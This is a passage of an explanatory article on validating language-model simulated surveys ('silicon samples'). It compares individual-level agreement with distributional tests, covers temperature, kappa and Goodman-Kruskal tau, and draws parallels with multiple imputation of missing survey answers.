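# Validating language-model survey simulations: individual agreement and distributional tests

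## What is a simulated survey?

A simulated survey is a set of survey answers that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces when told to answer as people with given characteristics. A researcher gives the model a profile of a person, say a 67-year-old Republican woman, asks it a survey question, records the reply, and repeats this for a thousand other profiles. A profile can include age, sex and party, or the person's answers to earlier questions. Social scientists often call the finished set of answers a silicon sample. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as silicon sampling and tried it on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020.

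Low cost is a large part of the appeal of simulated surveys. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 to have GPT-3 stand in for 2,107 people in one of their studies. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) gives faster turnaround as another reason to use them, as human surveys get harder to run.

### Who uses them

Businesses use simulated surveys to try out ideas before paying for human respondents. Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, quotes executives from CVS Health, the drinks maker Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú on its website. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study in which Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human respondents in 57 surveys about personal-care products.

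Aaru, a New York start-up, wins clients by rerunning their old surveys with simulated respondents. The accounting firm EY had surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries about their wealth, and 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's simulation put the figure at roughly 40%. Its co-founder Ned Koh told Fortune (2026) that 20% to 30% of people actually stay, and he counts the rerun as a success. It may have succeeded as a forecast of behaviour, but it missed the survey result by about 40 points. Anyone validating such a system therefore has to decide first whether it should predict what people do or what they tell an interviewer.

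Simulated answers have also reached the news. In March 2026 Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses, based on answers from people simulated by Aaru. Axios did not at first disclose this (New Statesman, 2026). At about the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online poll of 373 humans, according to Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, so nearly a quarter of the combined sample was artificial.

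Political campaigns have begun to look at simulated focus groups. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab said that a party might use one for internal brainstorming but should not use one to decide on an alliance (Karpas, 2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*). *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) asks whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in polls before the US midterms. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls of 14 Senate races had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the two-party margin, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

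Established pollsters are more cautious. Gallup is working with Simile on agents built from long interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter see promise in using simulated answers to pre-test questionnaires and model hard-to-reach groups, but they rule them out for Gallup's published population estimates. Agents like these, each modelled on one real person, are called digital twins; *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contrasts them with silicon samples, which start from demographic facts alone. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not create or model synthetic opinion. Pew has tested digital twins, however, and Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of them did a poor job of estimating the public mood and were especially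 prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the words so far. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", where their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

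The program picks one token by sampling. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, then chooses "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is from 0.44 to 0.77, and so on through the list. Over many runs, it picks "all" about 44% of the time. The program adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again.

A model answers a survey question in the same way. The researcher writes a prompt, which is the text the model continues, and ends it where the answer should come. Jurafsky and Martin point out that listing the allowed answers helps. The researcher can then have the program draw one answer or read the probabilities directly. One answer can begin in several ways, so its probability can be split among several words. To get the chance that a person voted for Trump, Argyle and colleagues ended the prompt with "In 2016, I voted for" and added up the probabilities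 of "Donald", "Trump", "TRUMP" and other variants. They did the same for Clinton and rescaled the two totals to sum to one.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The model first gives each token w a raw score s(w). A University of Washington lecture on language models has the formula that turns scores into probabilities at temperature T, where the sum runs over all tokens v:

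P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

At a temperature of 1, the draw uses the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely, until near 0 the most likely token is always drawn, while raising it makes rare tokens more likely. If the model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, "yes" rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2. Argyle and colleagues drew their answers at 0.7, a value they did not tune, which would raise the same 80% to 88%. The temperature setting alone can therefore make a simulated population more unanimous than the model's probabilities imply.

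All this assumes that the probabilities are spread across the answers. Most current models have been further trained to follow instructions, and they often put nearly all the probability on one answer as a result. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks the most probable token was more than a million times as probable as the second. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap that large would require a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

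The same thing happened with survey questions. Jang and colleagues asked the model 20 questions from Pew surveys under each of five profiles, repeating each combination 50 times at a temperature of 1. For 57% of the question-profile pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o is an old model now, but five other model families also strongly favoured a particular number. Users can't always change the temperature, either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

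If nobody needs simulated individuals, the model can estimate the distribution of answers directly. Jang and colleagues asked the model, in a single call, what percentage of the public would choose each option, and this more than halved the error against Pew's human results. However, this method doesn't produce simulated individuals, which many uses of a survey require.

### Silicon sampling step by step

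A model given no profile reflects the people who wrote its training text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country. Silicon sampling is a correction for this. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to a question, so 60% say yes overall. If group A wrote three-quarters of the training text, a model that reproduced this mix would say yes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70% of the time.

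Argyle and colleagues' remedy is to take the mix of profiles from somewhere trustworthy, and to ask the model only for the part that depends on the profile:

P(yes) = P(yes | A) × P(A) + P(yes | B) × P(B)

Here P(yes | A) is the probability that someone in group A says yes, which the model supplies, and P(A) is group A's true share of the population, which comes from a good human survey. If each group is half the population, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. Realistic profiles would require thousands of terms, so the researcher instead has the model answer once for each respondent in a nationally representative survey and counts the answers. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. This method corrects the mix of groups, but not errors in the model's answers for a group.

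In practice a profile is a short first-person text. One of Argyle and colleagues' prompts begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." Similar sentences give race, sex, income and age, and the prompt ends just before the person lists four words that typically describe Democrats. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". It then added more text ("My answers are not lies. They are the honest truth."), which the researchers' software discarded.

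Choices in the wording of a profile are easy to overlook. This template described every respondent aged 40 to 60 as "old" and every income above $150,000 as "upper-class", and it left out the sentence for any question a respondent had not answered. In another study, the profile was a mock interview that included a respondent's real answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 answered the twelfth.

Later work has used the same method with different models. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 at a temperature of 1 and generated several simulated answers for each real respondent.

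### Three simulators of the same population

It helps to have some idealised simulators to hold real ones against. Go back to the 1,000 people.

A **perfect simulator** draws each answer from the true distribution of answers among people with that profile. It answers yes with probability 0.8 for someone in group A and 0.4 for someone in group B. It uses no other information about the person, which is why Argyle and colleagues did not expect their simulated answers to match each respondent's own.

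A **mode predictor** always gives the most likely answer for the profile, so everyone in group A says yes and everyone in group B says no. Argyle and colleagues produced such answers in their voting study by counting any probability above 0.50 as a vote for the Republican. A model that returns the same answer on all 50 calls is at best a mode predictor, since that answer may not be the most common one among people with that profile.

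A **marginal copier** ignores the profile and draws every answer from the overall human distribution. If 60% of human respondents said yes, it answers yes with probability 0.6 for every profile. It needs only the human results, not a language model, which makes it a useful baseline. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) use a similar generator for this purpose in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*.

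| | Yes in group A (500 people) | Yes in group B (500 people) | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Perfect simulator | about 400 | about 200 | about 600 |
| Mode predictor | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Marginal copier | about 300 | about 300 | about 600 |

Anyone who has the human answers can compare a simulated survey with them in four ways. Individual agreement is how often the simulated answer for a person matches that person's answer. The aggregate distribution is the share of the whole sample that gives each answer to one question, and the marginal copier matches it as well as the perfect simulator does. A subgroup conditional is the distribution of answers within one group, such as group A or women over 60, and the marginal copier matches it badly. The joint distribution is how often each combination of answers to several questions occurs, such as wanting both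 lower taxes and more spending.

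## Why would a perfect simulator disagree with the people it stands for?

When the perfect simulator answers for the 1,000 people, its totals are correct, but about 400 of its individual answers differ from the people's own.

Argyle and colleagues expected this kind of mismatch. In their Study 3, GPT-3 read a respondent's real answers to eleven interview questions and then answered a twelfth. They compared patterns across the whole sample and did not score individuals. Their reason, given in both the 2022 preprint and the 2023 journal version, was that the program picks each answer at random from the model's probabilities, so one simulated answer need not match one person's. With enough simulated people, though, the overall distribution should match the human one.

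Argyle and colleagues give a stronger version of the argument in their appendix. People's answers also follow a distribution, they write, so even if GPT-3 and the humans shared exactly the same one, "we cannot expect them to match in any given case". The argument depends on some randomness in people's answers, whereas the main text attributes all the randomness to the program.

A simulated answer can differ from the recorded one because the program drew an unlikely answer, because people with the same profile give different answers, or because the person would have said something else on another day. Only the first reason depends on how language models produce text.

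### Taking away the random draw

If a researcher thinks random sampling causes the disagreement, they can remove or nearly remove the randomness, as Argyle and colleagues did in two studies. In Study 2, on voting, they read GPT-3's probabilities for the candidates' names instead of sampling an answer, so the temperature setting made no difference. In Study 3, they reran the interviews at a temperature of 0.001, which makes sampling almost deterministic. GPT-3 then answered "white" for everyone when the missing answer was the respondent's race.

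Without the draw, the perfect simulator becomes the mode predictor, which still misses 300 of the 1,000 people: the 100 in group A who said no and the 200 in group B who said yes. Nothing in the profile separates them from the rest of their group. In this example, the draw accounts for 100 of the perfect simulator's 400 misses and the thin profile for the other 300.

The draw explains even less of the disagreement for many recent models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the choices of 25 language models with people's in situations with two possible actions. Where people split about evenly, a model still gave its own favourite answer more than 91% of the time on average, so the draw can't be the main reason such a model disagrees with half the respondents.

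The other half of the argument, that a large sample should bring the overall distribution into line, depends on GPT-3's probabilities being right for each profile, a condition Argyle and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong probabilities. In Study 3, 8% of the human respondents who voted in 2016 chose someone other than Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, compared with 52% of the simulated voters. With almost 1,500 simulated voters, chance would move that share by two or three points at most.

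Later researchers have met the same problem. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of security surveys, researchers had each model estimate the distribution of answers repeatedly and concluded that random variation between runs could not explain the gap between the models and the human experts. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) shares Argyle and colleagues' premise that sampling tokens gives different decisions under the same prompt. Its simulated experiments reproduced most of the original hypothesis tests in operations management, but the distributions of decisions were far from the human ones. Random sampling is a reason to compare distributions, but it doesn't ensure that they will match.

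### How often should a simulator agree?

The expected agreement can be worked out exactly. Take the people who share one profile. Let p(k) be the share of them who give answer k, and let q(k) be the probability that the simulator gives answer k for that profile. The simulator has no information about a person beyond the profile, so within the profile its answer and the person's are independent, like the rolls of two dice. Both come out as k with probability p(k) × q(k). Adding over all the possible answers gives

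expected agreement = Σ p(k) × q(k)

and the figure for a whole sample is the average of this over its respondents.

A perfect simulator has q equal to p, so its expected agreement is the sum of p². A mode predictor puts all its probability on the most common answer, so its expected agreement is the largest p. In the running example:

| | Group A | Group B | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% | 60% |
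| Mode predictor | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Marginal copier | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 52% |

If each respondent were replaced with another real person chosen at random from the same group, the replacements would also agree with the originals about 60% of the time. That would not mean the replacements had answered the survey wrongly. Pollsters make this kind of swap whenever they draw a fresh sample, and they expect the totals to stay about the same.

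The perfect simulator still matches the totals because its misses cancel out. In group A, it predicts yes for about 80 people who said no, and no for about 80 who said yes. In group B, it makes about 120 misses in each direction. The mode predictor makes fewer misses, but within each group they all go in the same direction, so it predicts 500 yes answers instead of 600.

No simulator that uses only the profile can beat the mode predictor on expected agreement. The sum above is an average of the shares p(k), weighted by the simulator's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest share. The perfect simulator matches the mode predictor only when all the answers people give are equally common, or when everyone with the profile gives the same answer.

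On a yes/no question, a perfect simulator has only modestly lower agreement than always choosing the more common answer. If that answer has share p, the gap is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never more than 12.5 percentage points, reached at p = 0.75. With more answer options, the gap can be wider. Suppose people with some profile split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across a five-point scale. Always choosing the middle option agrees with 40% of them, while the perfect simulator agrees with only 26% on average.

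These figures are all expected values. In a single run with 1,000 people, the perfect simulator's result would typically be within about three points of 60%.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* gives some idea of how much a real profile leaves undetermined, using 14 questions from a Taiwanese election survey. Always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. A statistical model trained on demographic facts from the same survey was right 47.0% of the time, so demographics barely helped predict individuals' answers. Adding each person's answers to 28 other questions raised the best statistical model to 58.3%, and the best of three language models, which had no training on the survey, reached 52.1%. Even with a profile far longer than most silicon samples use, the best method tried got roughly four answers in ten wrong, though a better method might get more out of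 those 28 answers.

The researchers use these results to criticise earlier work, including that of Argyle and colleagues, for testing only distributions. They call individual prediction "a harder and more meaningful test". It is harder, but whether it is more meaningful depends on what the simulated survey is for. A user who wants to know how a population divides should prefer the simulator that scores 60% in the table to the one that scores 70%. The critics have a point about the marginal copier, which would pass any test that uses only the whole sample's answers to one question. But an agreement score should be compared with the perfect simulator's 60%, not with 100%.

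*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the common finding that language models reproduce the spread of a group's answers much more easily than they guess individuals' answers, in both the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. This contrast alone does not count against the models, because a perfect simulator would show it too.

### Correcting for chance does not help

Researchers often replace raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, use a weighted version of it to score predictions of Americans' attitudes to vaccines, alongside separate tests of the distributions. The basic formula is

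kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated sets of answers with the given overall shares. If 60% of the answers in each set are yes, it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The perfect simulator's kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.17, which most people would read as poor agreement. The mode predictor gets 0.40, because its chance agreement is only 0.50, and the marginal copier gets zero.

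The 0.17 is a value of Goodman and Kruskal's tau, a measure of how well one category predicts another, which the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed in 1954. Assunção, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Measure for Quantifying Predictive Dependence between Continuous Random Variables*, explain tau as a comparison of two random shuffles.

First, shuffle the 600 yes and 400 no answers among all 1,000 people and count how many people end up with the wrong one. On average it is 1,000 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 480. Then shuffle the answers only within each group. Group A now has 500 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 160 errors on average and group B has 240, so the total is 400. Tau is the proportion of errors that knowing the group removes:

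tau = (480 − 400) / 480 ≈ 0.17

Shuffling within groups assigns answers at random in each group's true proportions, as a perfect simulator does. The 400 errors from this shuffle are the 40% of people a perfect simulator disagrees with, and the 480 errors from the first shuffle are the 48% it would disagree with by chance. With these numbers, the formula for kappa becomes the formula for tau. In a large sample, where the simulated shares closely match the human ones, a perfect simulator's kappa therefore equals tau for any set of profiles and any list of answers.

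This complicates using kappa to grade a simulator. Tau measures how strongly profile and answer are associated among real people, so it depends only on the human data, and a researcher could calculate it before running a language model. A kappa well above tau is a sign that the simulator is favouring the most likely answers.

Goodman and Kruskal built lambda, a measure related to tau, on the mode predictor's rule of always guessing the most common answer. That rule gets 400 of the 1,000 people wrong when it ignores their group and 300 when it uses it, so lambda is (400 − 300)/400 = 0.25. Lambda can be zero even when the two variables are plainly related, as Urasaki, Tahata and Tomizawa (2025) point out in *Association measures for two-way contingency tables*. If 55% of group B had said yes instead of 40%, the best guess would be yes for both groups, so lambda would be zero despite the 25-point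 gap between them. Tau is zero only when there is no relationship at all, as *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) sets out.

The same limit applies to correlations between simulated and real answers. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Goodman (2024), the two statisticians wanted a version of R², the share of variance that a set of predictors explains, for categories. For a yes/no answer, their measure equals R². With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the variance over the whole sample is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the variance within the groups averages 0.20. The groups explain the remaining 0.04, which is one sixth of the total, or 0.17 again.

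The perfect simulator's answers and the real ones are related only through the profile, so their covariance is the variance that the profile explains, 0.04. Both sets of answers have a variance of 0.24, so their correlation is 0.04/0.24 = 0.17. The same reasoning applies to questions with a numerical scale instead of two answers, so there too the correlation equals the share of variance that the profile explains.

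A researcher who skips the draw and correlates the probabilities themselves (0.8 or 0.4 for each person) with the real answers gets a higher correlation of about 0.41, the square root of 0.17. According to the R documentation hosted by Quantargo, tau in a two-by-two table is the square of phi, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, which confirms the arithmetic. Drawing answers therefore squares the correlation. A profile that explained half of the variance, which would be very good for a survey attitude, would give a correlation of 0.71 for the probabilities and only 0.50 for the simulated answers.

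### Why GPT-3 did so well on votes

In Study 2 of the same paper, however, Argyle and colleagues did compare individuals and found strong agreement. They used the American National Election Studies surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each profile had up to ten items, including race, sex, age, ideology, party identification, church attendance and interest in politics. For each respondent, they compared the candidate GPT-3 rated more likely with the vote the person reported.

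| Agreement with the reported vote | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean to a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Cutting the probabilities at 0.50 made GPT-3 a mode predictor, so its expected agreement is the share of people with each profile who give the most common answer. Agreement should therefore be high where the profile nearly determines the vote and close to 50% where it barely predicts the vote. Almost all strong Republicans, for example, vote for the Republican. No guesser can expect to agree more often than the share who give the most common answer, so 97% agreement among strong partisans means that the profile left at most about 3% of their votes undetermined.

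Independents who lean to neither party are the opposite case. Argyle and colleagues cite research that describes them as the voters most conflicted about the two parties, least informed about politics and least interested in it. Kappa for them was 0.16 in 2012, 0.25 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020. Agreement alone can't show whether the profiles lacked useful information about these people or GPT-3 used the information poorly, though the earlier research makes the first explanation plausible.

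If Argyle and colleagues had drawn votes from accurate probabilities instead, agreement would have been lower everywhere. If 97% of the people with a given profile vote one way, a perfect simulator agrees with 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of them. If 60% do, it agrees with 52%. So the simulator that Study 3's argument is about would have produced a less impressive table in Study 2. Agreement would have fallen most, by up to 12.5 points, among people such as weak partisans, whose votes are fairly predictable but not certain.

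High agreement can also come from a group in which nearly everyone votes alike. GPT-3 matched 95% of liberals' votes in the 2016 election, but kappa was only 0.25. A program that answered "Clinton" for every liberal would have matched about as many. Argyle and colleagues regard kappa as unreliable in such lopsided groups, so they also report plain agreement. But neither figure is much use for judging a simulator when there is so little variation to reproduce.

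An experiment in the appendix shows how much the profile matters. Argyle and colleagues removed items from the 2016 profiles one or two at a time. GPT-3 could predict the vote from either party or ideology, though party was the better predictor. With no profile, GPT-3 gave every simulated person the same vote, and agreement fell to roughly chance.

GPT-3's vote shares also became less accurate as individual agreement rose. Agreement went from 85% in 2012 to 87% and then 89% in the next two elections, while the gap between GPT-3's Republican share and the survey's grew from 1.3 points to 4.5 and then 6.0.

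Studies 2 and 3 therefore conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could score individuals in Study 2 because knowing someone's party identification is almost enough to know how they voted. Few survey questions have such a strong predictor, so for most of them Study 3's approach of not scoring individuals is the better guide.

### People who change their own answers

A longer profile could make the independents predictable only if they have a settled answer for it to capture. Political scientists have known for decades that many people have no settled answer.

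*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives two examples from a panel interviewed in January and June 1980. One question asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. When answers were grouped as cooperate, middle, tougher or unsure, only 50% of people fell into the same category both times. On whether the government should cut its services, 49% did. If the January and June answers were unrelated, we would expect about 31% agreement on the Russia question and 30% on the services question, using the sum of products from earlier in this section. The kappa between people's January and June answers is therefore about 0.27 on both questions.

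Some of these people may have really changed their minds in six months, and two interviews can't rule that out. Zaller and Feldman point to studies with three and five rounds of interviews, which suggest that almost all of the change in answers is random.

Researchers disagree about where the randomness in people's survey answers comes from. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the public "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" on many issues and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions make them hard to report. Zaller and Feldman reject both views. They think most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer based on whichever ones come to mind.

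Their example is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild had interviewed at length about equality. Sartori could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work, so his answer on a given day would depend on which thought came to mind first.

A survey question can bring a thought to mind that changes the answer to the next one. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half were then willing to admit communist ones. Facts about a respondent are not enough to predict an answer that depends this much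 on the previous question. A simulated survey must at least ask its questions in the same order as the human one.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, the recorded answer is itself something like a random draw, as Argyle and colleagues assumed in their appendix. If the critics of Converse are right, the person has a stable attitude, but a simulator could in principle capture it and still miss what the person told the interviewer. Both cases lower the agreement score.

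The 40% yes in group B could come from stable or unstable answers. Perhaps 200 people are firmly for yes and 300 firmly for no, or perhaps all 500 are waverers who each say yes 40% of the time. A single interview gives the same result in both cases, and the perfect simulator agrees with 52% of the group in both. Only a second interview separates the two cases, because the firm people would all repeat their answers, while only 52% of the waverers would. With enough information, a simulator could get every one of the firm people right, but its best possible guess for the waverers would be right only 60% of the time, however long the profile.

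Real respondents seem to fall between these extremes, which limits how closely even a digital twin can match them. Suppose a twin had each panel member's exact odds of giving each answer to the Russia question and drew its answer from those odds. If people's January and June answers were also separate draws from the same odds, the twin would match the June answers about half the time, as the people's own January answers did.

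Some researchers allow for this by dividing a simulator's accuracy by people's own consistency, but accuracy can exceed that consistency. A program that predicted "no" for every waverer in group B would match 60% of their answers, while the waverers would match only 52% of their own earlier answers.

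## What goes wrong when individual agreement is maximised?

A researcher can raise a simulator's agreement score without giving it any new information about the respondents. The easiest way is to turn down the temperature. Suppose a model starts out as the perfect simulator of the 1,000 people, with the right probabilities for both groups, and the researcher lowers the temperature until agreement stops rising. On average, this happens:

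| Temperature | Agreement | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 94% | 31% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 68% | over 99% | 16% | 58% |
| near 0 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Individual agreement improves at every step, but the simulated gap between the two groups also widens, reaching 100 points by the end when the real gap is 40. The final survey makes the groups look completely opposed because it no longer reproduces the answers of the 300 people who differ from their group's majority. The overall figure is a poor warning sign because it barely moves at first and is only two points off at a temperature of 0.25, when the subgroup figures are already badly wrong.

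The mode predictor's 50%, in the last row, is the share of people in groups where most say yes, not the share of people who say yes. If 55% of group B had said yes instead of 40%, the mode predictor would have estimated the total at 100%, when the true figure would have been 67.5%. If 30% of every group held some view, its estimate for that view would be 0%.

Other ways of tuning for agreement also favour the mode predictor. Someone might compare twenty prompts, or fine-tune a model on real respondents' answers, and keep the version that matches the most people. The mode predictor has the highest agreement possible for a given profile, so a thorough enough search would end up with it.

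### Where the variance goes

The damage is easier to see by splitting the variance of the answers into two parts. The law of total variance says that for any answer Y and any set of profiles

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | profile)] + Var(E[Y | profile])

The first term is the average variance among people who share a profile, and the second is the variance of the profile averages. Together they equal the total variance. A person's difference from the overall average is their difference from their profile's average plus that profile average's difference from the overall average. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, within each profile, the differences above and below the profile's average cancel.

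In the running example, the first term is 0.20 (within the groups) and the second is 0.04 (explained by the groups), for a total of 0.24.

Now suppose a program predicts each person's group average, 0.8 or 0.4. No other prediction based on the profile has a smaller mean squared error, so a researcher who scores simulators by that measure will choose this program. But its predictions are identical within each group, so the first term, the within-group variance, is zero, and the total variance falls from 0.24 to 0.04.

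| | Squared error | Variance of the answers | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average (0.8 or 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 60% |
| Overall average (0.6 for everyone) | 0.24 | 0 | 60% |
| Mode predictor | 0.30 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Perfect simulator | 0.40 | 0.24 | 60% |

The perfect simulator has the largest squared error, larger even than that of a program that gives 0.6 for everyone regardless of group. A random draw from the right distribution has exactly twice the squared error of predicting the group average, because the person's answer and the simulated answer vary independently around that average. When the profile explains less than half of the variance, as is normal for survey attitudes, this doubled error is larger than the error from ignoring the profile.

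The mode predictor's variance, 0.25, is slightly higher than the human variance. The predictor also removes all the variance within the groups, but it moves the group averages to 1 and 0, which adds more variance between the groups than the predictor removed within them. Its variance depends on each group's majority answer. If most people in both groups say yes, the predictor gives everyone the same answer and the variance is zero. If half the people are in groups with a yes majority and half are in groups with a no majority, the variance is 0.25, however small the majorities.

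Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 51% of A and 49% of B say yes. The mode predictor gives yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B, which makes two nearly identical groups complete opposites. The overall share of yes answers (50%) and the variance (0.25) are still correct, so a check on those two figures alone would miss the error.

Questions with more than two answers allow larger distortions of variance in both directions. In the vaccine study by Huang and Lee, Claude Sonnet 4.6's most frequent answers had 1.64 times the variance of the human answers on one question, while GPT-5.4-mini's had about a quarter of the human variance.

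### The same mistake with missing answers

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, because people skip survey questions and the missing answers have to be estimated. This is called imputation, and a simulated survey is roughly imputation with every answer missing.

The standard way to fill in missing answers is multiple imputation. The statistician fills each gap several times, usually 5 to 20, with random draws from a model of the missing answers, then runs the same analysis on each completed copy of the data. The differences between the results show how much uncertainty the missing answers add. Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, described the goal as valid statistical inference for whoever ends up using the data, usually someone other than the person who filled the gaps. This goal is different from predicting each person's missing answers correctly.

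In *Missing data*, Salfrán, Jordan and Spiess (2016) use the term "hit-rate criterion" for judging an imputation method by how close its values come to the true ones. They extend an example of Rubin's in which some yes/no answers are missing at random. One method fills every gap with the majority answer among respondents, and the other draws each missing answer at random from the observed ones.

In the running example, suppose 400 of the 1,000 answers go missing and 60% of the remaining 600 are yes. The majority method fills every gap with yes and gets about 160 of the 400 wrong, while the random draws get about 192 wrong. But the majority method also raises the yes share to 76%, and the draws leave it at 60%. Salfrán and colleagues show that, for any true share, the majority method's expected error is never larger than that of the random draws, but its estimate of the share is almost always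 biased.

They give a second case that doesn't involve majorities. One method overestimates every missing value by a fixed amount, while another draws values from the true process, without bias but with a lot of scatter. If the scatter is large enough, the first method has the lower squared error, even though every average computed from its data will be too high.

Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, measured how far the damage spreads. Stef van Buuren, a Dutch statistician, generated an artificial population of a million in which two known characteristics explained only part of a numerical outcome. He drew samples of 1,000, deleted half the outcomes at random, and filled them in two ways. The first used the value that a regression predicted. The second added random noise to that prediction, with the same variance as the regression's own errors. He repeated this 200 times. When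 the characteristics were weak predictors, the averages were:

| | Truth | Prediction | Prediction plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the filled-in values | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share above the true 90th percentile | 10% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the stronger characteristic | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Prediction halves the error but distorts every statistic below it in the table. It misses about half of the most extreme people, and it makes the link between the outcome and the characteristic look tighter than it is, because the filled-in values lie exactly on the regression line. The mean is preserved, so checking only the mean would not reveal the problem. With strong predictors, the distortions were much smaller. The standard deviation fell from 1.15 to 1.11, and 9.1% of people were above the 90th percentile.

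A simulated survey contains no real outcomes, unlike these samples, in which half the outcomes were real. If van Buuren had replaced every outcome with its prediction, the standard deviation in the weak case would have been about 0.53, half the true value.

Van Buuren's textbook makes the same comparison in a section called *Imputation is not prediction*. The typical error was 0.725 for prediction and 1.025 for random draws, but prediction gave a biased regression slope and confidence intervals that were too short. *GraphInfer* (2026), which presents a statistical package, also tests filling in the overall average. The error was 0.85 standard deviations when missing values were predicted from the other variables, 1.00 with the overall average, and 1.19 with random draws. *GraphInfer* does not treat the larger error of the draws as a flaw, since "draws are for multiple imputation, not for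 prediction". The squared-error table above shows the same pattern, with the perfect simulator having a larger error than a constant.

The textbook recommends judging a method by whether its final estimates are right, instead of by its hit rate. Under the criteria in the preceding section, *How to evaluate imputation methods*, a bias of up to 5% of the true value is acceptable. The mode predictor gives an estimate of 50% when the true value is 60%, a bias of nearly 17%.

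A statistician imputing missing answers can estimate their distribution from the people who did respond, as van Buuren did to set the size of his noise, but a language model has to supply the distribution from its training. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities avoids the errors caused by always taking the most likely answer, but it reproduces any errors in those probabilities.

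### Guessing the race of voters

Those two sources of error can be measured separately when someone has both the probabilities and the true answers. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, had both for 6.4 million registered voters in North Carolina.

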